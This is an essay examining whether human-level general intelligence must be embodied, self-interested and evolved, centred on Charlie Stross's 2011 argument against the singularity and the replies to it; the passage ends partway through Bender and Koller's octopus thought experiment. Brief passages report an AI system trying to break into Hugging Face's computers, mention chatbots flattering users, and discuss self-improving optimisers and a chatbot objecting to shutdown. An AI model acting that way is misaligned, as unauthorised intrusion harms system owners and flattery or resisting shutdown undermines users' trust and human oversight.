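# Must human-level general intelligence be embodied, self-interested and evolved?

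## What exactly is being asked?

Human-level general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. The only undisputed example is humans, who have bodies, a strong interest in staying alive and a long evolutionary history. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine would need any of these to reach the same level. The novelist Charlie Stross set out a well-known version of the disagreement in a 2011 essay, which drew replies from singularitarians, people who expect machines to exceed human intelligence and then change the world very fast.

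Their name comes from the technological singularity. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical progress so fast that older ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge expected this between 2005 and 2030, and thought that once people could build a machine equal to a human, more intelligent ones would soon follow. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the prediction of runaway growth but grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. The dispute over bodies, interests and evolution is about reaching human level, so people can take either side of it whatever they think about runaway growth.

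### Which tasks count

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the usual name for a machine with human-level general intelligence, as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities, based on about a century of test results. Ten abilities each make up a tenth of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A machine that scores 100% is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

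The psychological theory itself includes more bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an earlier list of sixteen broad abilities, which includes smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement and physical coordination, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of the sixteen as physical or sensory. The exclusion is not complete, since they kept sight and hearing but dropped touch and smell, and one of their speed tests is moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse.

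Older ideas of a human-level machine were broader and included physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics and "grease a car", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a test in which a machine must work as a competent cook in any kitchen. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If she is right, people adopted the narrower definition partly because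 it was convenient.

It also has a principled defence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, hold that physical skill makes a system more general but should not be required for AGI. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes a "Helen-Hawking" machine, named after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed by illness. Such a machine would think at human level without human-level senses or dexterity, and might need only a screen, keyboard and mouse to interact with the world.

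In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) respond to the suggestion that navigation and motor control belong to robotics and not to AGI. They reply that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language too, leaving only abstract planning and reasoning. They add that planning itself depends on physical facts, since nobody can plan a feasible route without knowing how much headroom there is or what load the floor will bear. This shows that the boundary of AGI is a choice, but not that it should include navigation and motor control, because a planner can know these facts without having a body.

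The choice of definition can decide the answer. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the test-based definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, or under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Assessing it under economic definitions required evidence about how much human labour the systems could replace. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge, but it is hard to deny that people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

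If the list of tasks includes repairing a car, a machine must be able to control some kind of body to pass, so the definition already settles the question of embodiment. If the list is purely cognitive, it remains an open question whether a machine could complete it without ever having had a body. That is the more interesting question, and physical tasks are better treated as a separate requirement with its own name. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical AGI" for a system that can act effectively across many tasks, environments and bodies. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a still more demanding milestone, a population of AIs that could keep running and copying itself if every human died. It would have to mine quartz, make chips and keep the power stations working, presumably with robots.

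None of these definitions mentions consciousness, which means having experiences, such as feeling pain. Intelligence, in the sense used here, concerns what a system can do. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition for that reason, and because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. A system might be able to do everything on Hendrycks and colleagues' list without feeling anything, or might feel a great deal but be able to do very little. Some theorists think that feeling is part of what makes reasoning possible. Evidence can bear on that claim about intelligence, which is separate from the question of whether machines feel anything.

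### Bodies, meanings, interests and origins

Most of the modern test cases are chatbots built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, that is trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. A separate program then adjusts the connections so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability, as Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, repeating this over a vast body of writing. Developers usually then train the model with rewards. People compare its answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely, or a program checks whether its code runs or its sums are correct and rewards success. The model needs no body at either stage, but people with bodies wrote the text and judged the answers. The inheritance objection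 is the claim that language models owe their abilities to those embodied, evolved people.

*Embodiment* means having a body through which one continuously senses and acts on the physical world. A cat is embodied in this sense, but a chatbot is not, even though it runs on physical computers. Murray Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, explains that a human or a cat perceives and acts without a break, from one confined place in a lasting world that it shares with others. An operator could suspend a language model for a week between one word and the next without changing its answer, but a child cannot pause halfway through catching a ball. Connecting the model to a robot is not enough to make it embodied. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), embodiment depends on a closed loop, in which sensing guides action and action changes what the machine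 senses next.

A simulated character, such as a walking figure in a physics simulator, has the loop without the physical world. Tan and Jaiswal would call it embodied, since their definition allows virtual environments. Ma and Narayanan (2026) would disagree, because in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* they define embodiment as requiring presence in physical space. The stricter definition is more helpful, because under the looser one a piece of software could meet the requirement for a body.

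A paralysed person may seem to lack embodiment but still has it. Stephen Hawking could hardly move, but he saw and heard the room around him and acted on it through a speech device. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, four academics who argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current AI is already generally intelligent used his case to show that intelligence does not need motor ability. His case is evidence against a need for dexterity, but much weaker evidence against a need for any body at all.

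*Internal embodiment* means sensing and regulating the body's own states, such as hunger, temperature and pain. A person who gets thirsty and drinks is doing this, and so is a paralysed person whose body holds its temperature steady. A thermostat comes close, but the temperature it senses and corrects is the room's, and the thermostat is no worse off if the room freezes. A computer that speeds up its fan when its chip overheats comes closer, but a language model running on that chip ordinarily receives no signal about the heat and does nothing to control it.

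*Grounding* is whatever connects words or other symbols to the things they are about. Someone who has bitten into a lemon can connect the word "lemon" to the fruit, while a dictionary connects it only to other words. Ma and Narayanan think a program can have grounding without a body, provided that its symbols correspond to something outside themselves that behaves consistently, as a file name corresponds to a file the program can open or delete. A thermostat is a difficult case because its reading is causally connected to the temperature, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. Whether a chatbot's words have the right kind of connection is one of the main points in dispute.

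*Self-interest* means caring about one's own survival and welfare for their own sake. "Caring" here describes how a system's goals are arranged, whether or not it feels anything. A deer running from a wolf is a clear case. A delivery robot that returns to its charger is not self-interested if it does so only because a flat battery would stop the deliveries. Staying charged is then an *instrumental goal*, one it pursues only as a means to another goal. The same goes for a simulated character that dodges bullets because its training rewarded a high score. A chatbot that writes that it does not want to be switched off is harder to classify, since the sentence might come from a goal of its own or from similar human sentences in its training text. Ma and Narayanan think intelligence does not require self-interest. In their view, an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could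 be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

An *evolved origin* means descent from ancestors that natural selection shaped, through inherited differences that affected how many offspring survived. Crows and people have one. A programmer can imitate evolution by copying the best-performing versions of a simulated character with small random changes and discarding the rest, but the programmer decides what counts as doing well, and nobody decides that in nature. The thermostat and the chatbot were designed and have no such ancestors, although the inheritance objection complicates this for the chatbot.

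### Needed to arise, or needed to operate

Masons who build a stone arch rest the stones on a wooden frame until the last one is in place, and then they can take the frame away. The frame is needed to build the arch but not to keep it standing.

The same distinction applies to minds. Hawking could walk and reach normally as a child and fell ill as a young man, so his later work shows that a mind can operate with very little movement, but not whether it could have formed that way. Morris and colleagues can consistently leave physical tasks out of their definition while allowing that a system might have to be embodied to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. The two stages are easier to separate in machines than in people, since engineers could train a system in a robot and then copy what it had learned onto a computer with no robot attached. Of the three conditions,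 evolution concerns only how an intelligence arises. A body or self-interest might be needed at either stage, and evidence about one stage does not necessarily apply to the other.

### What "must" could mean

Someone who says that a human-level intelligence must have a body might mean that this follows from the definition, as a widow must have been married. Anyone who counts car repair among the tasks such an intelligence must be able to do has already made a body necessary. No experiment could refute this claim, because it follows from how the term is defined.

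They might instead mean that the laws of nature require embodiment, just as an aeroplane must push air downwards to stay up. This is a far stronger claim, because it means that no disembodied system could ever reach human-level intelligence, however much anyone spent on it. A single clear counterexample would refute it.

Or they might mean that it is required in practice. A company could, within the laws of physics, file every part of a car by hand, but to sell cheap cars it must use machine tools. Ma and Narayanan, despite their title, come close to accepting a practical requirement. They argue that a sufficiently rich digital environment could substitute for the physical world, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment because such an environment is so hard to build. Cheaper computing or a better simulator might also remove a practical requirement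 that held ten years earlier.

Tan and Jaiswal also predict that most discerning researchers will not be fully convinced that a system is an AGI until it has successfully controlled a robot for a long period in uncontrolled surroundings. This is easy to confuse with the earlier claims. They may well be right about what it would take to persuade people, but a machine could meet the definition of AGI for years before anyone agreed that it did.

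It is especially hard to tell whether a feature is a natural requirement for general intelligence when humans are the only example. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) counts a feature as a requirement only if a system without it would be unable to acquire and use skills across some substantial range of domains. This is the right test, but a feature can't be shown to pass it just by observing people, because an ordinary adult has the body, the self-interest and the evolved brain all at once. Bakshi's argument that grounding is a requirement rests partly on a theory about how human concepts grow out of bodily experience, which is evidence from the same single example. To separate the features, we need cases in which some are present and others are missing or much reduced, such as people born without certain senses or limbs, or machines.

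## What did Charlie Stross argue, and how did singularitarians reply?

Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows a family through a technological singularity, and many readers assumed that he expected one. He corrected them in a June 2011 blog essay, "Three arguments against the singularity", and summarized his case as Santa Claus doesn't exist. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) shared the essay on 22 June, and by the end of the month the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) was recounting the debate that followed.

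The essay deals with three ideas: human-equivalent AI, "uploading" (copying a person's mind into a computer) and the suggestion that we already live in a simulation. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces it in full. The central argument about AI takes up one dense paragraph, which breaks down into five steps:

1. Superintelligent AI, if it comes, will come by way of human-equivalent AI.
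2. Human intelligence emerges from human physiology.
3. It survived natural selection only because it somehow helped humans to survive and reproduce.
4. Whatever improved the evolutionary fitness of primates is of little use to a machine, or to people who want useful work from a machine they paid to develop.
5. Developers will therefore leave such things out.

Stross concludes that human-equivalent and superintelligent AI are both unlikely. He expects developers to build AI without laziness, emotional instability, a need to sleep about 30% of the time, or "motivations of its own". He does not want a self-driving car that argues about where to go, or a robot housekeeper that spends its day watching contact sports on television. He also sees an ethical deterrent. If a conscious program had rights, switching it off might be murder, and society might restrict the research as it restricts destructive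 research on human embryos.

None of this makes human-equivalent AI impossible, and Stross doesn't claim that it does. He writes that he cannot prove there will be no singularity and can only guess at the odds, which he thinks are poor. A reader's comment on *Stross on Singularity*, economist Robin Hanson's reply, quotes a still weaker statement from Stross: "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". His case rests on incentives. A farmer buying a tractor does not want one that eats oats and shies at dogs, even if an engineer could build it. Years later, in *dude you broke the future*, Stross (2018) made the point more generally, warning that science fiction tends to dwell on the surface of new technologies and neglect how people will use them.

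Stross's conclusion doesn't follow from the fifth step alone. Even if developers leave out sleep, moods and private motives, they could still build human-equivalent AI unless it requires those things, and Stross never argues that it does. If "human-equivalent" means resembling a person, with a person's drives and inner life, then human-equivalent AI requires them by definition. But a machine could then do every task on Hendrycks and colleagues' list without being human-equivalent, and Vinge's route to superintelligence needs only the abilities. If "human-equivalent" means able to do what people can do, Stross needs evidence that the abilities depend on the drives, and he offers none.

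The gap is easy to miss because the essay doesn't clearly separate intelligence, consciousness and having aims of one's own. Stross begins with intelligence, then asks whether we want machines to be "conscious and volitional". Some of his critics noticed at the time that he and the commenters on his blog were treating intelligence and consciousness as the same thing.

One commenter under the essay said the usual way to close the gap is to claim that people want things from machines that only a conscious being with a will could provide. The examples were understanding language, taking hints, driving a car and playing chess. The commenter doubted that this would work, since machines had already done half the list with "no consciousness required". Since then, machines have begun to drive paying passengers around several cities and hold long conversations in which they pick up hints. Whether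 they understand the conversations is disputed, but nobody had to solve the problem of consciousness to build them.

### Where the body comes in

The five steps of Stross's argument mention physiology but don't include the claim that a machine must have a body. He comes closest to that claim in the passage on uploading, where he writes that humans "are not evolved for existence as disembodied intelligences". He suspects that the hardest part of uploading a person would be the body and its interactions with its surroundings. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared a human mind in a world of pure software to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. This is plausible for uploaded people, who would have spent their lives in bodies, but it gives little reason to expect the same difficulty in a machine that never had a body to miss. Even for uploads the difficulty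 may be manageable, since anyone able to simulate a whole brain could probably simulate a body for it too.

A comment under the essay applies the point to AI directly. Stross probably wrote it, but CodeProject's copy omits the commenters' names. The commenter argues that a human-equivalent intelligence in software would probably spend its first few months after being switched on "emitting white noise and trying to eat its left foot", like any baby, because learning to deal with the physical environment is hard. The commenter allows that shortcuts may exist but doubts that they will be available at the start. The commenter also suspects that a conversational AI would not be much use unless it had first spent a long time learning about the world.

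Another commenter questioned the commercial sense of spending five to fifteen years "raising" a computer when much better hardware would be on sale after five. But unlike a child, software can be copied, which weakens this objection. A company would have to raise only one machine, and it could spread the cost over millions of copies.

The suspicion about conversational AI was a clear prediction that proved wrong. Language models learned mainly from text, with no infancy in a physical environment, and huge numbers of people find them useful. One could defend the comment by counting the reading of billions of pages as "learning about the world". That is reasonable, but it gives up the comparison with a baby, whose learning depends on physical acts such as putting its foot in its mouth.

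Stross also answered an interviewer's questions by email, and the interviewer published extracts during the 2011 debate. When asked what milestone would convince him that human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away, he named a good functional simulation of a neuron together with a working block-level model of the brain and the peripheral nervous system. He warned that hormones, the immune system and glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) might complicate this. He offered an alternative milestone, a household robot that could clean the toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans, and wrote that he would "start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition" if anyone showed him one.

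The household test is harder than it sounds. One reader of the interview described in detail what cleaning a toilet involves. Bowls vary in shape, seats may be wood or plastic, and dust, mineral deposits and other dirt each need different treatment. There may be a carpet on the lid and a pile of magazines on the tank, which the robot must move and put back. A person can do all this with one brush and a bottle of cleaner. Stross was right that tasks people consider trivial can be very hard to automate, and robots still do housework much less dependably than people do. But language models reached professional standard in many kinds of desk work without dependable household robots or a working model of the brain, so neither milestone turned out to be a good warning sign for cognitive ability.

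In the emails, Stross compared asking about the chances of machines improving themselves to joining a debate about powered flight in 1901 and asking when someone would develop an ornithopter (a machine that flies by flapping its wings) that could lay eggs. The ornithopter question assumes that the artificial version will work like the natural one and will also acquire its other habits.

### An AI whose self is its user

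Stross thought that useful AI could still be interesting, and his essay describes an idea of the novelist Karl Schroeder's that Stross used in his own novel *Rule 34*. On this view, consciousness is a mechanism for modelling the internal states of a body, normally one's own. Some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an external object, and others are convinced that they are dead. If the mechanism can go wrong in these ways, perhaps an engineer could deliberately direct it at another person. The resulting AI would centre its sense of self on the human it served and perceive that person's needs as its own.

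Stross writes that such a machine might harm its user by accident, but would be no more likely to turn on the user deliberately than people are to shoot themselves in the head. He also sees practically no chance that it would try to raise itself to a higher level of intelligence with different motives.

The two comparisons don't fit together well. A hand perceives no needs and makes no plans, but Stross wants a machine that can take hints and work out what its user needs. Such a machine has goals, even if they all concern someone else, and greater intelligence would help it achieve them. For example, a devoted assistant that could not cure its user's illness might do so after improving its own medical reasoning. The design also protects only the user. An AI that treated one person's needs as its own could still help that person cheat a neighbour.

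Stross describes a highly capable machine with no self-interest, and presents it as something people could build and might want. So he cannot consistently hold that intelligence requires self-interest. He thinks that *human* intelligence includes self-interest and that customers will prefer machines without it.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

On an online forum where many singularitarians wrote, one reader said the essay's main problem was anthropomorphism, or ascribing human traits to things that are not human. The reader wrote that Stross should study optimisation processes, and that an AI need not care about itself to value becoming smarter. An optimisation process is anything that steers events towards outcomes that score higher by some measure. Suppose a program plans delivery routes, can rewrite its own code, and selects whatever action makes the routes shorter. If a better search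 method would shorten them, the program will improve its search method, even if it feels no vanity or fear.

The charge is only half fair. Stross predicts machines without moods, laziness or ambitions of their own, and most of his critics would have agreed with him. But the charge does apply to his treatment of the human traits as part of human equivalence, and to his assumption that a machine with no ego would have no reason to improve itself.

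Another forum member challenged the prediction by listing what the obedient servant would have to do: clean and repair the flat, buy groceries, cook lunch, drive its owner around town, and recognise a heart attack and respond in time. A machine that could learn all of that would already have broad abilities. Stross seems to assume that such a servant would need a great deal of extra, purpose-built machinery before its learning and reasoning could run out of control, but he does not say what that machinery is. This is the most damaging reply because it starts from his own description of what customers want and requires no assumption about machines' motives.

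A commenter under the essay, signing as Simon, also pointed out a general weakness in incentive arguments. Simon could name half a dozen people, Simon included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences". Stross's forecast would fail if even one person able to build such a machine did so. The ethical deterrent has the same weakness, since a law against the research would restrain only those who obeyed it.

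Hanson complained that Stross hardly disagreed with the people he was criticising. He wrote that the essay was "strong on emotion, but weak on argument" because most thoughtful singularity fans would accept that designers of hand-coded AI would make it solicitous and free of human failings where they could. In his view, the essay left the important questions unanswered: when AI would arrive, how fast it would improve, whether the growth would be concentrated in one place, and what it would do to the world economy.

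Stross had linked with approval to Hanson's own doubts, but these, like Thorstad's, were about runaway growth and not about reaching human level. In a post called "The Betterness Explosion", Hanson questioned whether one machine could quickly improve itself beyond everyone else. He argued that "intelligence", like "betterness", names an average over many separate abilities, and he saw no reason to expect a single discovery that would raise them all together.

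### Birds, aeroplanes and brains

The best-known exchange began when the journalist Alex Knapp defended Stross. In *What’s the Likelihood of the Singularity* (2011), Knapp agreed that human-level AI was unlikely, partly because biological and machine intelligence differ profoundly. He expected computer chips to stop improving steadily in about fifteen years. He wrote that computers could solve chess problems but were hopeless at long-term strategy, so grandmasters could still beat or draw with them. IBM's Watson had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which Knapp attributed largely to its fast buzzer. He believed that nobody could simply work around our ignorance of how people think, and that this ignorance would limit AI for centuries.

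The chess example was already out of date, since the program Deep Fritz had beaten the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. Knapp also listed pattern recognition, parsing ambiguous meaning and learning as things computers did badly. That was fair in 2011, but neural networks then improved most in these areas.

Michael Anissimov, a singularitarian blogger, answered Knapp and Stross together. He wrote that they were being "anthropocentric in the extreme" if they thought true intelligence required an exact copy of the human brain. "Did we need to copy a bird to produce flight?" he asked. He added that engineers did not copy fish to make submarines or horses to make cars, and he saw nothing mystically different about intelligence.

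This only partly answers Stross, who had made nearly the same comparison with his ornithopter. His point was that engineers would leave out the eggs, not that they would have to copy the bird. The two men disagree about which features of human thought are necessary for intelligence, as lift is for flight, and which can be left out, as egg-laying can. No example from aviation can settle that. The analogy works better against Knapp, who did hold that we cannot build intelligence until we understand our own.

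Anissimov's examples show that machines can sometimes use quite different means to reproduce a function that evolved in animals. But each machine performs only one function, which its makers chose in advance. A car outruns a horse on a road, but it cannot graze, step over a fallen tree or reproduce. People value general intelligence because nobody has to choose its tasks in advance. The success of cars makes it likely that machines can match any given ability, but it is weaker evidence that one machine will match them all.

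The roboticist Rodney Brooks had drawn a more cautious lesson from aviation in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He imagined that researchers working on "artificial flight" in the 1890s travel by time machine to the cabin of a Boeing 747 and spend a few hours in the air. They return home knowing that flight is possible on a grand scale, and set to work on reclining seats and double-glazed windows. Brooks aimed the story at AI researchers who studied abstract reasoning in isolation. It shows that a working example reveals little about which of its parts are essential. People who say that intelligence needs a body may have mistaken an incidental feature for an essential one, and so may people who say that it needs only symbols or text.

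Aviation pioneers also had the advantage of being able to measure lift. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about two hundred small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and could tell which ones worked better. They also borrowed from birds, whose twisting wingtips suggested a way to control an aeroplane's roll. So the history of flight supports copying nature selectively, guided by measurement. Singularitarians in 2011 had a mathematical theory that might have filled the role of aerodynamics, AIXI, which is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideally intelligent agent.

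AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives a program of length *L* bits the weight 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so a program ten bits shorter counts for 1,024 times as much. This weighting comes from Solomonoff induction, an earlier theory of prediction. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs by weight. The definition includes no body, evolutionary history or feelings, which shows that one can precisely define intelligent action in any environment without describing a human being.

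No computer can run AIXI, however, because the list of programs is infinite and there is no general way to tell which would ever finish. The key objection came from a participant in the debate who was unimpressed by Anissimov's reply. This person wrote that nobody doubts general intelligence is possible without imitating humans, but that a useful approximation of AIXI would be much harder to find than an understanding of human intelligence. AIXI is as far from a working human-level machine as the abstract idea of a computer with infinite memory is from a real supercomputer. Another participant protested that Solomonoff induction had great practical as well as theoretical significance.

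The objection was right about AIXI but wrong about the alternatives. Engineers made progress by training large neural networks, whose design borrows loosely from the brain, to predict text. They neither approximated AIXI nor worked out how people think. Their method is somewhat related to the theory behind AIXI, because predicting text and compressing it are essentially the same task. A word to which a model gives probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to store, so a word with a probability of one in eight takes three bits, and a model that predicts better can store the same text in less space. But the engineers found out what worked mostly by experiment, not by deriving it from the theory.

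Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, used a version of the flight analogy in his 2021 essay "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI" to answer people who thought AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. Birds seemed just as complex, mysterious and efficient in 1900, yet people flew soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight, without first learning how birds fly so well. Kokotajlo suggested that the size of a neural network and the amount of training it receives might matter for AI in the way engine power mattered for flight. Once those were large enough, a comparatively crude design might work.

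This argument is better than Anissimov's because Kokotajlo specifies what has to increase, which makes it testable. Progress since 2021 has gone largely the way he suggested, with larger models and longer training producing abilities that nobody had designed in detail. But the argument does not show that AI can do without a body. More engine power helped people who already had wings, and it would not have lifted a machine without them. A sceptic about disembodied AI can say that a body is like the wings, and that a text-trained model will improve with scale without ever reaching human-level general intelligence. Only the performance of the models can refute that objection.

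### How the premises have fared

Stross took the first step of his argument, that superintelligence comes by way of human-equivalent AI, from Vinge. That step now looks doubtful because AI systems have developed unevenly, far surpassing most people at some mathematics and programming while failing at things a child can do. A machine might become superhuman at improving AI before it reached human level at everything else. This makes the essay less reassuring, since even a sound argument against human-equivalent AI would not rule out something more powerful and less human.

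On any scientific view of the mind, human intelligence emerges from human physiology, but that doesn't show whether intelligence could also arise from something else. A firefly's light emerges from the chemistry of its abdomen, yet light bulbs produce light without that chemistry. A defender of Stross could give a better answer using the inheritance objection, which implies that language models still depend on human physiology. Stross did not make that argument in 2011, when hardly anyone expected AI to come from predicting text.

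The claim about natural selection is roughly right, but it isn't enough to support Stross's argument. It explains why a capacity spread among our ancestors, but not what the capacity is good for now. Solving differential equations didn't help our ancestors have more children, but people can solve them because abilities that were useful in other ways also apply to equations.

For the same reason, the claim that such traits are of little use to a machine's owners is wrong as stated. Foresight, language, quick learning and skill at guessing what other people want presumably all helped primates survive, and employers pay well for them all. The claim is convincing only if one thinks just of Stross's examples of sleep, laziness and instability, which employers would happily do without.

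His prediction that developers would leave out the unwanted traits has been partly right. Language models do not sleep or get tired, and companies train them to be helpful. But both Stross and Hanson pictured engineers deciding what to include, and Hanson wrote of "hand-coded" AI. Developers instead train a language model on human writing, which is full of fear, vanity and stubbornness, and then try to train out the traits they don't want. This is technically difficult and does not always work.

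Stross also misjudged what developers would want. The novelist Ramez Naam made a similar case in a guest post on Stross's blog, later updated as *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Naam wrote that very little work was being done on strong AI, meaning AI with something like a full human mind, because nobody had an incentive to do it. Within a few years companies were competing to build general AI. Under the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, an AGI must be "highly autonomous" and do most paid kinds of work better than people can, and autonomy is close to what Stross thought buyers would refuse. By 2026 heads of AI companies were using the singularitarians' word. According to *August 2026 AI links* (2026), a collection of excerpts, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced in July that "we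 are now, like, in the singularity". Both have products to sell, so their remarks are poor evidence that a singularity is under way, but strong evidence that companies have an incentive to pursue general AI.

### The serving hand and the commanding brain

Stross ended his discussion by predicting that there would be no explosion of machine intelligence, fast or slow. Instead, "increasingly solicitous machines" would sense and respond to people's needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He thought people would be at risk of disaster only if they harboured self-destructive impulses.

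The first part of this was a good forecast for 2011. Assistants that respond to people's needs are now common, and chatbots are solicitous, sometimes to the point of flattery. People still set most of the goals. In a piece excerpted in *August 2026 AI links*, the programmer and author Andrew Stellman describes software engineers who no longer write code but direct AI agents that write it, while a person keeps the final judgement.

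But "hand" is the wrong word for the agents that Stellman describes, because a hand carries out movements that a brain has planned. These agents receive a goal and work out most of the steps on their own. They do much of the thinking but almost no manual work, and nearly all of them still can't hem jeans. A machine can be highly intelligent and still take orders, as many human employees do, but Stross's contrast between serving and commanding doesn't allow for that.

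Stross's remark about risk has held up least well. It assumes that a machine without motives of its own could endanger us only if we wanted it to. Another excerpt in the same collection discusses an AI system that tried to get into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its author insists that there was "no mind" behind the attempt, only a huge number of blind tries, one of which had some success. If that is right, a machine with no wishes caused the trouble, which counts against Stross.

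Stross is still a sceptic, but his complaint has changed since 2011, from nobody wanting human-equivalent AI to companies selling something else under that name. In November 2023 he gave a talk in Stuttgart titled "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) summarises its theme as a warning against relying on the ideas of twentieth-century science fiction, which he believes are taking society in a direction it probably does not want. In *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, an undated social-media post under the name cstross, he announced that the singularity "has been cancelled" and that we are getting a "spamularity" instead, an endless supply of machine-made spam good enough to convince gullible people that it is intelligent.

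In August 2026 Stross published a post on why he does not use AI to write. He had a financial stake, as one of the authors covered by a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл* that Stross accused AI developers of living off other people's creative work and of making their services as attractive as possible so they could charge for them later. He would accept a model that ran on his own computer and worked like a spell-checker. It could list the scenes of a manuscript in order, note where each character appears and map how often each name comes up. Here he describes the serving hand as something he wants, whereas earlier he had predicted it.

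In a passage of the same post that *August 2026 AI links* reproduces, Stross sees no reason to credit the models with sentience. He calls them "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment" and says they have no way to connect the text they manipulate with real-world phenomena. He suggests that people think otherwise because evolution made us quick to infer intentions. Someone who finds lion droppings and notices that the gazelles have left the watering hole should assume lions are nearby, and someone who reads fluent text similarly expects a mind behind it.

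That may well explain why people are so ready to see minds in chatbots, but it cannot show that they are mistaken, since people who sense an agent are often right. Stross's argument depends more on the claim about embodiment, which is new. In 2011 he gave reasons why people would not build a certain kind of machine, but by 2026 he was describing a kind they had built and objecting that, without a body, its words are not connected to anything.

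## Can a mind without a body understand what words mean?

Stross's complaint that language models cannot connect their text with real-world phenomena is much older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read its output. The word "horse" in a book means something only because readers know about horses. Harnad thought the symbols in the AI programs of his day depended on people for their meaning in the same way.

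Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead to more characters we don't understand. Someone who already spoke another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would never learn what any of the words meant. He adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, and that is roughly what a language model gets.

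Harnad proposed that words get their meaning through the senses. A child who sees horses stores something like copies of the shapes they cast on the eye, and gradually learns which features distinguish a horse from a mule or a stone. The name "horse" attaches to those features. Once the child can also recognise stripes, we can explain that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the child could identify a zebra at first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad thought the rest of a language could grow from a basic set of grounded words in the same way.

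To ground the word "horse", a machine might need only a camera and practice at sorting what it sees, although Harnad expected movement to matter as much as sensing. He also noted that grounding is strictly a problem for modeling the human mind, not for AI in general. If symbol manipulation alone produced all the intelligent performance people wanted, they would have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. Human-level general intelligence concerns what a system can do, so the grounding problem is an obstacle to it only if ungrounded symbols make a machine worse at its tasks.

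### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. For example, someone who says "it's cold in here" may intend you to shut the window. A model that learns only from text is given the expressions but not the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two match up.

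In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. It handles small talk well. When the castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks, and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't give a useful answer.

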